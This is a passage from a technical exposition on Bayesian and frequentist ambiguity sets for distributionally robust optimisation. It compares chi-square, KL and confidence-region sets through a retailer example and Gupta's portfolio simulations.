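At ε = 0.1, the value at risk is 0.9487 for γ = 0 and 0.9475 for γ = 0.05 or −0.05. The weights at γ = 0 are the average of the weights at the other two points, so if the value at risk were convex in the weights, it could not be higher at γ = 0 than at both of those points. Gupta proves non-convexity for this posterior. The formula in his proof does not hold this close to γ = 0, but his conclusion is correct. For other posteriors with three or more scenarios, he cites numerical checks that show non-convexity in most examples.

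Geometers know this failure from the study of floating bodies. A solid's floating body is the part that never goes under water as the solid floats in every possible position. *Halfspace depth for general measures* (2021) relates the floating body to the region left after removing every half-space whose probability is below a given level. According to *Data depth and floating body* (2018), a triangle has no floating body in the strict sense, which requires every line touching the body to cut off the same area. Convex bodies that are symmetric about a centre always have one. The shop's three probabilities fill a triangle. Removing all the half-spaces that hold 10 per cent still leaves a region, but some lines that touch it cut off more than 10 per cent, so the region lacks the guarantee.

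Symmetry also explains why a smallest set exists for normal posteriors. Their value at risk is v·μ + z√(vᵀΣv), where z is the 1 − ε quantile of the standard normal distribution, and this is convex in v. Normal observations with a known variance and a normal prior give an exactly normal posterior, so a smallest set exists at every sample size in that case. In the triangle, the value at risk violates convexity by only about 0.001 between those points. In practice, the lack of a smallest set matters less than finding a convex bound that is not much larger than necessary.

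### Turning a bound into a set

The construction follows from the theorem. It starts with a convex function φ(v) that is never below VaR(v) and doubles when v doubles. The ambiguity set is the closed convex set whose support function is φ. Any such φ gives a valid set, and a tighter bound on VaR gives a smaller one.

Gupta starts with a bound that needs only the posterior mean μ and covariance Σ. Cantelli's inequality states that a quantity with mean m and standard deviation s exceeds m + ks with probability at most 1/(1 + k²), whatever its distribution. Setting this probability equal to ε gives k = √((1 − ε)/ε), which is 3 at ε = 0.1. Under the posterior, v·θ has mean v·μ and standard deviation √(vᵀΣv), and so

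VaR(v) ≤ v·μ + √((1 − ε)/ε) √(vᵀΣv).

The right side is the support function of the ellipsoid

(θ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − μ) ≤ (1 − ε)/ε.

This set is the elliptical credible region with a different number on the right-hand side, which depends only on ε, not on the number of unknowns. The guarantee is exact for any amount of data and any model with a finite posterior covariance, provided that μ and Σ are accurate. Users can also cut off any part of the ellipsoid outside the parameter space, such as negative probabilities, without losing the guarantee, because the posterior puts no weight there.

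When the mean loss has a limit, using the ellipsoid with ε = 0.1 means that the estimated mean loss plus three posterior standard deviations of the mean loss must stay within that limit. Standard solvers handle constraints of this form efficiently, even with many decision variables.

For a list of scenarios with a Dirichlet posterior, the ellipsoid becomes the chi-square set

Σ (θᵢ − μᵢ)² / μᵢ ≤ (1 − ε) / (ε(τ₀ + 1)),

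where τ₀ is again the sum of the posterior parameters.

A second set uses more of what we know about the Dirichlet distribution:

Σ μᵢ log(μᵢ / θᵢ) ≤ log(1/ε) / τ₀.

The left side is KL(μ, θ), with the centre μ as the first argument. Because of this order, every distribution in the KL set gives each scenario a positive probability, while the chi-square set can include distributions that give a scenario zero probability.

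The proof rests on a standard fact: if one draws independent gamma variables Y₁, …, Y_d with shape parameters τ₁, …, τ_d and divides each by their sum, the result has the Dirichlet distribution. The event v·θ ≥ t is therefore the same as

Σ (vᵢ − t) Yᵢ ≥ 0.

The terms of this sum are independent, which makes its tail easy to bound. Divide the sum by a positive number λ, take the exponential and apply Markov's inequality. For λ larger than every vᵢ − t, the probability of the event is at most

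∏ (1 − (vᵢ − t)/λ)^(−τᵢ).

With the best choice of λ, this bound falls to ε once t reaches the largest value of v·θ on the KL set. That value is therefore an upper bound on the value at risk, so the KL set has the required guarantee by the theorem.

The KL set is harder to optimise over than an ellipsoid, but with plenty of data a chi-square set of nearly the same size can replace it. KL(μ, θ) is close to half the chi-square sum when θ is near μ, so the matching squared radius is 2 log(1/ε)/τ₀. Gupta's paper omits the factor of 2. Without it, the set would be too small at ε = 0.01 even in large samples, with a failure probability of about 1.6 per cent.

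Bertsimas and colleagues get a different set by bounding the value at risk with the conditional value at risk, which is convex and never smaller. Their setting is different, but the bound works equally well under a posterior, and one can build the set directly from posterior draws. With 1,000 draws and ε = 0.1, the set consists of every weighted average of the draws in which no draw has a weight above 1/100. Building the set from draws suits mixture models and other models whose posterior has no formula, although the guarantee then holds only up to sampling error.

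Another option is to tighten Cantelli's inequality. *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications* (Mercadier and Strobel, 2021) gives a sharper bound for distributions with a single peak. For k above about 1.3, it is 4/9 of Cantelli's 1/(1 + k²), which reduces the multiplier at ε = 0.1 from 3 to 1.86. A Dirichlet posterior qualifies if all its parameters are at least 1, because every weighted sum v·θ then has a single peak. A uniform prior ensures that the parameters meet this condition.

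### The large-sample benchmark

How much larger are these sets than they need to be? With finite data there may be no smallest set to compare them with. As data accumulate, however, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem makes the posterior approach a normal distribution, for which a smallest set does exist. Gupta therefore takes as his benchmark the ellipsoid

(θ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − μ) ≤ z².

At ε = 0.1, z is 1.28 and the squared radius is 1.64.

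He proves that if one enlarges the benchmark by any fixed percentage, however small, the probability that the enlarged set has the posterior guarantee tends to one as N grows. If one shrinks the benchmark by any fixed percentage, the probability that the smaller set lies inside every convex set with the guarantee also tends to one. The benchmark itself has no proven guarantee at any particular sample size, so anyone who needs one has to use a somewhat larger set.

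A set is near-optimal if it eventually fits inside the benchmark enlarged by a constant factor, which may depend on ε but not on N or d. The factor is √((1 − ε)/ε)/z for the chi-square set and √(2 log(1/ε))/z for the KL set.

| ε | Normal quantile z | Chi-square set relative to the benchmark | KL set relative to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 2.38 | 2.13 |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 2.34 | 1.67 |
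| 0.05 | 1.64 | 2.65 | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 4.28 | 1.30 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 10.23 | 1.20 |

The two columns diverge because of the tails. Cantelli's inequality covers every distribution with the given mean and variance, including one with its top share ε concentrated far from the rest. A posterior that is close to normal has no such concentration. The KL bound uses the actual tail of the Dirichlet distribution and becomes relatively more accurate as ε falls. The chi-square set is the smaller of the two only for ε above about 0.22. The set based on conditional value at risk does better than either in the limit, with factors of 1.37 at ε = 0.1 and 1.15 at ε = 0.01.

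None of these factors grows with the number of scenarios, whereas the corresponding factor for a credible region does.

A later result suggests that a KL set could come close to the benchmark. *Sharp Deviations Bounds for Dirichlet Weighted Sums* (Belomestny, Ménard and colleagues, 2023) bounds the probability that v·θ exceeds a level t under a Dirichlet distribution. The upper and lower bounds are normal tail probabilities evaluated at about √(2τ₀K), where K is the smallest KL(μ, θ) among parameters with v·θ ≥ t. Setting √(2τ₀K) equal to z gives a KL set with squared radius z²/(2τ₀) instead of log(1/ε)/τ₀. At ε = 0.1, the squared radius falls from 2.30/τ₀ to 0.82/τ₀.

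For the shop's thirteen counts, the smaller KL set gives a worst-case stock-out rate of 0.483, close to the exact quantile of 0.475. But we can't yet rely on this method in general, because the bounds of Belomestny and colleagues require large posterior parameters for the scenarios with the lowest and highest weights. A set that must work for all v therefore needs large parameters for every scenario. The bounds also shift the parameters by one count, which matters when the counts are small.

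### The 20 scenarios again

For the retailer, τ₀ is 220, ε is 0.1 and the limit on the mean loss is still 100. With a chi-square set, her margin is again the standard deviation of the losses, 10, times the radius.

The chi-square set has a squared radius of 9/221 = 0.041, which gives a margin of 2.0. The KL set has a squared radius of 2.303/220 = 0.0105 in KL divergence. Doubling this to convert it to the chi-square scale gives a margin of about 1.45. The benchmark's squared radius of 1.642/221 gives a margin of 0.86.

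| Set | Margin | Highest estimated mean loss allowed | Posterior probability that the true mean loss then exceeds 100 | Share of the posterior inside the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible region | 3.5 | 96.5 | about 1 in 10 million | 90% |
| Chi-square set | 2.0 | 98.0 | 0.13% | 2.7% |
| KL set | 1.45 | 98.55 | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| Benchmark | 0.86 | 99.14 | 10% | less than 0.00001% |

The last two columns use the normal approximation. Even the KL set is more cautious than she asked for, since its failure probability is 1.6 per cent and she would accept 10 per cent. The sharper Cantelli-type bound would give her a margin of 1.25, and conditional value at risk would give about 1.2.

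The worst-case distributions also become less extreme. A scenario two standard deviations worse than average becomes 40 per cent more likely under the chi-square set and 17 per cent more likely under the benchmark, instead of 70 per cent.

The KL margin of 1.45 is an approximation that works best when losses are spread fairly evenly on both sides of their mean. If the whole loss instead falls in a single scenario with an estimated probability of 1 in 20, and the standard deviation is the same, the exact KL margin is about 1.7. The chi-square margin stays at 2.0.

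If an approximate guarantee is enough, Gupta suggests choosing the radius by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out data. His results imply that a good radius shrinks like 1/√N and need not grow with the number of scenarios. The retailer could reasonably search between the benchmark's margin of 0.86 and the KL set's 1.45.

### Where the smaller sets do badly

The chi-square set is a poor choice when ε is small. If the retailer lowered her tolerance to 0.01, the margin for the chi-square set would rise from 2.0 to 6.7, compared with 4.0 for a 99 per cent credible region and about 2.0 for the KL set. In large samples, the chi-square set is smaller than the elliptical credible region only when there are at least 6 scenarios at ε = 0.1, 12 at ε = 0.05, or about 70 at ε = 0.01.

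The KL set does not have this problem with ε, but it too is worthwhile only with more than a few scenarios. With three, its large-sample size equals the credible region's at every ε, because the chi-square quantile with two degrees of freedom is 2 log(1/ε). With two, the KL set is larger than the credible region, and there is no reason to use either because the exact smallest interval is available.

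With the shop's few scenarios and only ten weeks of data, the elliptical credible region has a worst-case stock-out rate of 0.57 for an order of 15. The KL set gives 0.60 and the chi-square set 0.68, so both are more cautious than the region they are supposed to improve on. Part of the elliptical region's advantage comes from a normal approximation that is doubtful with so few records, whereas the guarantees for the other two sets are exact. Even so, the owner gains nothing from using either of those sets. If the stock-out rate is all she wants to limit, she should merge the other two demand levels and use the quantile of 0.475.

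Gupta finds a similar reversal in a simulation with 15 scenarios and ε = 0.1. With fewer than 20 observations, the KL set extended further in some directions than a chi-square set with the radius of a credible region. Measured relative to the value at risk, the chi-square sets came close to their large-sample size almost at once, while the KL sets took longer. The constants in the table of near-optimality factors are therefore a weak guide with only one or two observations per scenario.

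Constraints that are not concave can eliminate the advantage. Suppose the retailer must publish an error bound x such that the true θ lies within a distance x of her estimated probabilities. The parameters that break this constraint surround the ambiguity set, so no flat boundary can separate them from it, and the proof fails at step 3. Gupta shows that for one constraint of this kind, a convex quadratic function of θ, any set with the posterior guarantee must in large samples be about as large as a credible region in at least one direction.

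Several concave constraints at once need care for the same reason. A requirement that all of them hold is generally not concave, even if each one is. With the smaller sets at ε = 0.1, two limits could each fail with a posterior probability of up to 10 per cent, so the probability that at least one fails could be up to 20 per cent. A credible region covers all constraints together. A smaller set can give the same assurance if ε is divided among the constraints, as Bertsimas and colleagues do in their setting. A retailer with ten limits would use ε = 0.01 for each. The KL margin would then be about 2.0 per constraint, still well below the credible region's 3.5, but the chi-square margin would be 6.7.

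## Choosing between a posterior-based and a frequentist set

For the retailer with 20 scenarios and 200 weeks of records, a 90 per cent confidence region gives a margin of 3.7 over the estimated mean loss, while the benchmark for posterior-based sets gives 0.86. Very little of this difference comes from the prior. The posterior feasibility guarantee is weaker than the frequentist one, and frequentist sets with a similarly weak guarantee are almost as small as the benchmark.

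### Credible and confidence regions compared

Replacing a confidence region with a credible region saves almost nothing once there is plenty of data. Over repeated samples, the maximum likelihood estimate (the parameter that makes the observed data most probable) scatters around the true parameter. Given a single sample, the posterior scatters the parameter around its posterior mean. In large samples both distributions are close to normal with the same covariance, so an ellipsoid of the same size captures 90 per cent of either. Both kinds of region are then larger than the benchmark by the factor

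√q / z,

where q is the 1 − ε quantile of the chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for each free parameter, and z is the normal quantile that sets the benchmark's radius.

| Free parameters | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 2.37 | 1.67 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 4.16 | 2.63 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 8.49 | 5.01 | 3.96 |

For a fixed ε, the factor grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. It falls as ε gets smaller, so the number of parameters matters most when the decision-maker tolerates a fairly high probability of failure. Even with one parameter the factor is above 1, because a central 90 per cent interval leaves out 5 per cent at each end, while the benchmark leaves out 10 per cent.

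Gupta proves that, as data accumulate, any credible region almost certainly extends beyond the benchmark by about this factor in at least one direction. The usual divergence balls do so in every direction. His result for confidence regions is a little weaker, since it shows only that some share of samples must produce a region this large. A confidence region that may miss the truth in 10 per cent of samples can be tiny in those samples.

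Some recent Bayesian work, including *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities*, still uses full credible regions and accepts the larger size.

### One decision at a time, or all at once

Take the constraints v·θ − t ≤ 0, where the decision is a pair (v, t): a plan with losses v, and a limit t that the retailer promises its mean loss will not exceed. An ambiguity set allows the pair when t is at least h(v), the largest mean loss over the set. Gupta shows that a closed convex set has the frequentist guarantee for these constraints only if it is a confidence region:

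1. For every v, the set allows the pair (v, h(v)).
2. The guarantee covers all allowed decisions together. In at least a share 1 − ε of samples, then, v·θ* ≤ h(v) for every v at once.
3. A closed convex set consists of exactly those points that satisfy all these inequalities, so in these samples θ* lies in the set.

A confidence region provides its guarantee for every constraint. A frequentist therefore has to accept a set large enough for all of them, even if she needs the guarantee only for linear or concave constraints.

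The posterior guarantee requires Pr(v·θ ≤ h(v) | S) ≥ 1 − ε for each v separately. If it instead required v·θ ≤ h(v) to hold for all v at once with posterior probability at least 1 − ε, the set would have to be a credible region, by the same three steps.

One can weaken the frequentist guarantee in the same way, by requiring only that for each true parameter θ* and each plan v fixed in advance, v·θ* ≤ h(v) in at least a share 1 − ε of samples. When the sample is large, a set of the benchmark's size around the observed frequencies meets this weaker requirement. The table shows the retailer's margin for all four combinations, using the normal approximation.

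| | Each decision separately | All decisions at once |
|---|---|---|
| Frequentist guarantee | 0.91 | 3.7 |
| Posterior guarantee, uniform prior | 0.86 | 3.5 |

The prior's pseudo-counts lower the margin by about 5 per cent in both columns, while protecting each decision separately cuts it to a quarter in both rows.

### Why the saving needs concavity

The error bound that the retailer might have to publish can fail on every side of her set. If she measures the distance between θ and her estimate μ in posterior standard deviations, the constraint is

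(θ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − μ) − x² ≤ 0,

which is a convex quadratic function of θ. An ambiguity set allows any x that is at least the distance from μ to the farthest point of the set. With the benchmark, she could publish x = 1.28. But the benchmark holds almost none of the posterior, so the true distance would almost certainly be larger. For a bound that holds with 90 per cent probability, her set has to extend to 5.2 in at least one direction, as a credible region does.

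This is one constraint with one number to choose, so the saving disappears even though the guarantee still applies to each decision separately. Gupta's version centres the quadratic on the true parameter, and he assumes that the posterior mean converges to it faster than 1/√N. Posterior means do not normally converge that fast, but centring the constraint on μ gives the same conclusion without the assumption.

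For problems with no concave formulation, Gupta recommends keeping the number of parameters small, if necessary by simplifying the data before fitting the model. With few parameters, a credible or confidence region isn't much larger than the benchmark.

### Choosing a plan after seeing the data

A margin of 0.91 is enough for any plan fixed in advance, but a frequentist might use 3.7 because the retailer chooses her plan for how good it looks in the data.

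Suppose the 20 scenarios are equally likely, and she can choose any plan whose losses have a true mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. All these plans are equally good, but sampling error makes some look better. After 200 weeks, the best-looking plan typically has an estimated mean loss of about 97. With a margin of 0.91, she would promise a mean loss of at most 98 and be wrong in practically every sample. The error in the estimate for the best-looking plan is 10√(C/200), where C approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 19 degrees of freedom. Covering this error in 90 per cent of samples requires a margin of 3.7, the same margin the confidence region gives.

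A Bayesian calculation takes the data as given, so the plan that the optimisation selects is also fixed. A guarantee that holds for each plan separately therefore covers the selected plan, without any correction for having searched through many plans.

Yet in this example the Bayesian margin of 0.86 would also fail in practically every sample. The posterior guarantee still holds, because it is an average over the prior, which makes such a tie extremely unlikely. If the probabilities came from her uniform prior, the best of these plans would typically have a true mean loss 9 or 10 below 100, so an apparent advantage of 3 looks real to her. Kuhn and colleagues leave Bayesian guarantees out of their survey's statistical chapter because these guarantees concern average-case rather than worst-case performance, and the tie shows how much the two can differ.

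The prior lets the decision-maker search freely without a larger margin, a benefit that the table of margins does not show. But she has to believe that the prior describes how much the plans really differ.

### When the solver uses more than the data

The Bayesian argument also fails unless the decision is independent of θ given the data, which is Gupta's condition. A solver that uses random numbers satisfies this condition if the numbers carry no information about θ.

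He constructs a case that violates it. The one unknown, θ, has a normal posterior with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and the ambiguity set runs from μ − 1.28 to μ + 1.28. The decision-maker chooses a weight v between −1 and 1 and promises that vθ will not exceed a limit t. The objective is constant, so every allowed pair is optimal. If the solver returns v = 1 when θ is above μ and v = −1 when it is below, each time with the smallest allowed t, the promise fails whenever θ lies outside the interval. This happens with probability 20 per cent instead of 10.

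With more parameters, the probability of failure can be far greater. If θ lies outside a closed convex set, some linear constraint holds throughout the set but fails at θ. Someone who knew θ could always find that constraint, so the probability of failure could rise to the posterior probability outside the set. That would be 99.97 per cent for the retailer's KL set, which holds 0.03 per cent of the posterior, but still 10 per cent for a 90 per cent credible region.

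In practice, θ is unknown, but a hold-out sample contains information about it. Gupta worries about problems with several optimal decisions, where someone uses a hold-out sample to choose between them. That person could avoid the difficulty by updating the posterior with the hold-out data before building the set, or by breaking ties with a rule that ignores the hold-out data. A confidence region needs neither precaution because its guarantee covers every allowed decision.

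### When Bayesian sets pass a frequentist test

With enough data, a posterior-based set can also meet a frequentist standard for the decision it actually produces. Gupta proves that for each constraint, the share of repeated samples in which the chosen decision violates it is at most ε in the limit. The result needs several conditions:

- The constraints are linear in θ.
- The true problem has exactly one optimal decision.
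- The model contains the true distribution, and the true parameter is not on the edge of the parameter space.
- The posterior and the maximum likelihood estimate both become normal, and the difference between the estimate and the posterior mean shrinks faster than 1/√N.
- The ambiguity set shrinks towards a point, and the problem is regular enough for the robust decision to converge to the true optimum.

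The theorem's most important condition is that only one plan is optimal. As data accumulate, the chosen plan then settles on that optimum, and the retailer is in nearly the same position as if she had fixed the plan in advance. When all plans tie, the choice never settles and the theorem does not apply. Near-ties are a concern with finite data. The standard error of an estimated mean loss is 0.7 after 200 weeks, so she cannot reliably separate plans whose true means differ by less than that, and the theorem does not give the amount of data she would need.

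Linearity is less restrictive than it looks, because adding auxiliary variables to the decision lets one rewrite any closed concave constraint as a linear one. One then has to check that these variables stay within bounds.

Gupta concludes that the extra protection of a confidence region may be unnecessary for someone who cares only about the decision she will carry out. He accepts that the frequentist guarantee is arguably stronger than the posterior-based one, because it holds for all measurable constraints and any solution method.

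### Frequentist sets that ignore the number of scenarios

Frequentists can use the same idea without a prior. Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, simulated a shop with a fixed order of 30 units and 30 observations of demand. He built a KL ball around the observed frequencies, with a radius that makes it a 95 per cent confidence region in large samples. He then checked how often the range of expected losses over the ball contained the true expected loss. The range contained it in 99.6 per cent of 1,000 runs with 5 possible demand levels, and in every run with 10 or more.

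The usual radius comes from a chi-square quantile whose degrees of freedom are the number of demand levels minus one. Lam points out that the degrees of freedom are the number of quantities to be estimated, which here is one, the expected loss from an order of 30. When he used one degree of freedom, coverage was between 94 and 96 per cent regardless of the number of demand levels.

Such a ball usually does not contain the true distribution. If demand is continuous, it never does, because every distribution in the ball puts all its probability on values already observed. But the bound still works, and in Lam's simulations with continuous demand its coverage was 92 per cent with 20 observations and 94.5 per cent with 50.

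Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, extend this from a fixed decision to an optimisation problem. They choose the radius of a divergence ball so that the best worst-case cost over the ball is an upper confidence limit for the lowest achievable expected cost. For a one-sided limit at level 1 − ε, the radius comes from the 1 − 2ε quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. In large samples, the worst-case mean loss of a plan is then approximately

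estimated mean + √(quantile / N) × standard deviation.

At ε = 0.1 the quantile is 1.64, which equals the squared radius of Gupta's benchmark (1.28²). The retailer's margin would be 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the benchmark, and the difference again comes from the pseudo-counts. Gupta's claim that his sets are smaller by a factor of order √d therefore holds for comparisons with confidence regions, but not with frequentist sets in general.

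The two sets have matching sizes, and they also share a weakness. The confidence limit is exact in large samples only if the true problem has a single optimum, a condition that Gupta's frequentist result also requires. The limit is for the cost of the best possible decision, but a single optimum allows it to also apply, in large samples, to the decision the retailer actually makes.

For problems with several optima, Duchi and colleagues derive the limiting coverage, which depends on how the estimation errors of the optimal decisions vary together. In the example where all plans tie, their formula reduces to the probability that a chi-square variable with 19 degrees of freedom is at most 1.64, which is practically zero. Raising coverage to 90 per cent would require replacing 1.64 with the quantile 27.2, which would make the ball as large as a confidence region again.

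### Paying for the decisions on offer

Lam also shows how to cover all decisions at once without assuming a single optimum. He sizes the ball using a quantile of the largest squared error over all available decisions, with each error measured in standard errors. This quantile depends on how much the losses differ between decisions, not directly on the number of scenarios.

If the only decision is an order quantity, he finds the squared radius q approximately by solving

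Pr(C ≥ q) + (L/π) e^(−q/2) = ε,

where C has a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. L measures how much the pattern of losses changes as the order moves from its lowest to its highest value. When L = 0, all orders have perfectly correlated losses and q is the ordinary one-degree quantile, 2.71 for a two-sided band at ε = 0.1. If the losses at the two extremes have a correlation of 0.54 and the pattern changes as directly as possible between them, L is 1 and q rises to about 3.8. This is a modest increase compared with the 27.2 of a 19-parameter confidence region.

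At the other extreme, the retailer might be able to choose any combination of losses across the scenarios. The largest squared error then has a chi-square distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, and Lam's ball grows to the size of a confidence region. This agrees with Gupta's theorem that a frequentist guarantee for all linear constraints requires a confidence region. Most real problems lie between these extremes.

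Choosing from a short list of alternatives is one such case. *Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty* (2025) sizes its ambiguity set to cover a vector of means instead of the whole distribution, so the relevant dimension is the number of means. For a retailer comparing five plans, that dimension would be five, whether she distinguishes 20 scenarios or 2,000.

She could also divide her tolerance by five and allow each plan a 2 per cent chance of failure. By the normal approximation, her margin would be 1.45, the same as for the Bayesian KL set, and the guarantee would hold however she chose among the five. This method would require a margin of 3.7 only if the list had about a million plans. The approximation is unreliable that far into the tail, but the comparison suggests that a confidence region is more conservative than necessary for a choice among a few plans.

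### Optimality for very small failure probabilities

The comparison changes if the decision-maker wants failure to become less likely as data arrive. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) study methods that predict the cost of a decision from observed frequencies over a finite list of scenarios. Disappointment occurs when the true expected cost of the chosen decision exceeds the prediction. They look for the lowest predictions for which the probability of disappointment falls at least as fast as e^(−rN) under any true distribution, where N is the number of observations and r is a rate chosen in advance.

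They prove that the unique best method is DRO over all distributions P with KL(P̂, P) ≤ r, where P̂ is the observed distribution, even though they do not require the method to involve a worst case or an ambiguity set. The proof uses Sanov's theorem, which gives the exponential rate at which large gaps between observed frequencies and true probabilities become less likely as the sample grows.

This set has the same form as Gupta's KL set, whose squared radius is log(1/ε)/τ₀. If the tolerated failure probability ε falls like e^(−rN) and the prior's pseudo-counts in τ₀ are negligible, that squared radius equals r, so the Bayesian and frequentist arguments lead to the same set. This is consistent with Gupta's KL set coming closer to his benchmark as ε falls.

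The result is much less useful for a fixed tolerance of 10 per cent. Because r stays constant, the ambiguity set does not shrink around the observed distribution as N grows, and the retailer would keep paying a margin for ever-greater safety. The optimality also applies only to the exponential rate. The textbook finite-sample version of Sanov's theorem multiplies e^(−rN) by (N + 1)^d, which is about 10⁴⁶ for 200 observations and 20 scenarios, so she can learn nothing from such a bound about the failure probability after 200 weeks.

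### Separating the prior from the model

Differences between Bayesian and frequentist radii can also come from different modeling assumptions. The credible radius in *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* shrinks like N^(−1/2), while a Wasserstein radius that works for any distribution of 25 returns shrinks like N^(−1/25). Halving the credible radius takes four times as much data, compared with about 34 million times as much for the Wasserstein radius. The faster rate comes from assuming a well-behaved family of distributions with a fixed number of parameters, and a frequentist who made the same assumption would get the same rate.

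Even the parametric model is not always necessary for the faster rate. The balls of Duchi and colleagues have a margin that shrinks like 1/√N for data from no particular family of distributions, because the balls only have to bound the optimal cost.

When the model and the type of guarantee are the same, the prior still has two advantages. It lets the user search among plans without weakening the guarantee, and it gives Gupta's chi-square and KL sets an exact guarantee even for small samples, where Lam's bound fell short of its target.

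A retailer with few records, concave constraints and a prior she trusts has good reason to use the KL set. If she doubts the prior but has plenty of data and one plan that is clearly best, a frequentist ball with one degree of freedom gives her a margin close to the benchmark's. If she has a short list of plans, she can divide her tolerance among them. The large confidence region is worth using despite its size when she has very many nearly equally good plans and no reliable prior, or when she does not yet know which constraints she will face.

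## Testing the sets on portfolios, with good and bad priors

Many of the results in favour of smaller sets hold only as the amount of data goes to infinity. One can test how a set behaves with a few hundred observations by inventing a true distribution, drawing data from it, building the set, optimising over the set to choose a decision, and calculating how that decision performs under the true distribution. Repeating this many times gives the share of samples in which the decision breaks its limit. Gupta runs this test on investment portfolios, and his experiments are a good template for checking a set before relying on it.

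### The design

An investor divides her money among 12 funds, each holding the shares of one American industry, and may keep some in cash, which earns nothing. She wants the highest expected monthly return, subject to a cap on conditional value at risk, here the average loss over the worst tenth of months. Each scenario is the set of 12 returns from one past month, and θ gives the probabilities of these months. The smaller sets are suitable for both the expected return and the risk, and the robust problem takes the worst case of each.

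Gupta sets ε at 0.1, starts from a uniform prior and compares four sets. Two are the near-optimal chi-square and KL sets. The other two have the same centres and shapes but use the radius of a confidence region, so any difference in results comes from size alone. He also includes three methods with no ambiguity set. One is the sample average, which treats the observed frequencies as the truth. The other two are an equal split among the 12 funds and the portfolio with the lowest variance in the sample, and he scales each down whenever its risk in the sample exceeds the cap.

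For each setting, he simulates 1,000 data sets from one fixed true distribution. This is a frequentist test of the ambiguity sets, which have only a posterior guarantee.

### More data

In the main experiment, the true distribution assigns equal probability to each of 72 months between December 2008 and December 2014, and the risk cap is 3 per cent. The number of observations, N, goes up to 1,000.

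With the sample average, the true risk exceeded the cap in about half of the runs, even with the most data. More data cannot fix this, because the optimisation pushes the estimated risk up to the cap, and the true risk is then about as likely to be above it as below. The near-optimal sets kept the true risk under 3 per cent in at least 90 per cent of runs. Their returns were fairly close to those of the sample average and varied much less from run to run.

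The confidence-region versions also stayed within the cap, but often by investing nothing. The table shows how often this happened, alongside the radii given by the formulas for the two chi-square sets.

| Observations | Radius, near-optimal chi-square set | Radius, confidence-region chi-square set | Runs with nothing invested, confidence-region chi-square set | Runs with nothing invested, confidence-region KL set |
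|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 91% | 99% |
| 300 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 51% | 81% |
| 400 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 13% | 27% |
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 3% | 6% |

Gupta attributes the empty portfolios to the risk cap, saying that no other portfolio was sure to satisfy it. This can't be the whole reason, because in his formulation halving an investment halves its risk, so a small enough investment always satisfies the cap. The expected return explains the pattern better. Healthcare had the highest ratio of mean return to standard deviation of any industry in these months, with a mean of 1.68 per cent and a standard deviation of 3.80. With 300 observations, its worst-case mean (the mean minus the radius times the standard deviation) is about 1.1 per cent over the near-optimal set but −0.4 per cent over the confidence region, so an investor who relies on the confidence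 region prefers cash.

By the same formulas, the confidence region would need about 3,600 observations to become as small as the near-optimal chi-square set is with 300.

Some frequentist sets are smaller. With 300 observations, a ball with one degree of freedom, like those Duchi and colleagues propose, would have a radius of only 0.07. A ball large enough to cover the mean returns of every possible mix of the 12 funds would have a radius of about 0.25, and the investor would usually still invest. Gupta tested neither, so his results are strong evidence against oversized sets but provide little evidence about whether a prior is worth having.

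The main experiment also favours the prior. The true distribution is uniform over the 72 months, and so is the prior's mean, so all 72 pseudo-counts move the estimate toward the truth. Gupta partly addresses this by repeating the experiment with an uneven true distribution. He sorts 120 months of returns into 36 groups of similar months and gives each group a probability equal to its share of the months, from 0.8 to 10 per cent. Many of the rare groups contain extreme gains or losses, which makes them hard to learn about and costly to ignore. The results were largely the same.

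### More scenarios

Next, Gupta held N at 300 and lengthened the list of scenarios, always using the most recent months. Every method did worse as the list grew, because it had to estimate more probabilities from the same amount of data. The sample average kept a reasonable return but broke the cap more often. The near-optimal sets stayed under the cap with returns fairly close to the sample average's, while the confidence-region versions deteriorated quickly and had practically stopped investing by about 100 scenarios. A repeat with 700 observations gave similar results.

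The radii fit this pattern. As the number of scenarios increases from 25 to 100, the radius of the confidence-region chi-square set rises from 0.34 to 0.63, while the radius of the near-optimal set falls slightly.

But the experiment changes the market conditions along with the number of scenarios. A list of 100 months includes the 2008 financial crisis, while a list of 50 does not, so some of the shift into cash near 100 scenarios must come from the crisis months. Isolating the effect of the number of scenarios would require drawing every list from the same period.

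### A prior that favours the wrong month

Gupta then makes the prior deliberately bad. He returns to the 72 equally likely months and 300 observations, but raises the first month's pseudo-count step by step while leaving the others at 1. He picks this month because an investor certain of getting that month's returns would hold only cash, which has the lowest possible true expected return.

With the KL set, the portfolio broke the risk cap in more than 10 per cent of runs only once the pseudo-count reached about 175. With a prior that strong, the posterior still gives the first month a probability of about 33 per cent on average after 300 real observations, although the true probability is 1.4 per cent. At a pseudo-count of 300, the KL portfolio's average return fell below that of the confidence-region version, so the larger confidence-region set would have been a better choice with this prior.

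These reassuring thresholds depend on how the prior is wrong. Gupta's prior exaggerates a month in which investing is a bad idea, so part of its effect is to make the investor more careful. An optimistic prior can do damage with far fewer pseudo-counts. If it understates a plan's mean loss by one standard deviation of the monthly loss, then with 300 observations, about 40 pseudo-counts are enough to cancel the KL set's whole margin. A plan that only just met its limit in the calculation would then break it in about half of all samples.

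More data makes up for either kind of prior, as long as the prior gives the true parameter some weight. When Gupta kept the pseudo-count at 175 and raised N to 1,000, performance improved steadily, even though the posterior probability of the favoured month is still about 15 per cent at N = 1,000. The mistaken belief doesn't have to disappear, because the error that a fixed prior adds to an estimated mean shrinks like 1/N, while the margin shrinks only like 1/√N and so eventually covers the error. In the example of the optimistic prior, 1,200 observations would reduce the error to about half of the margin.

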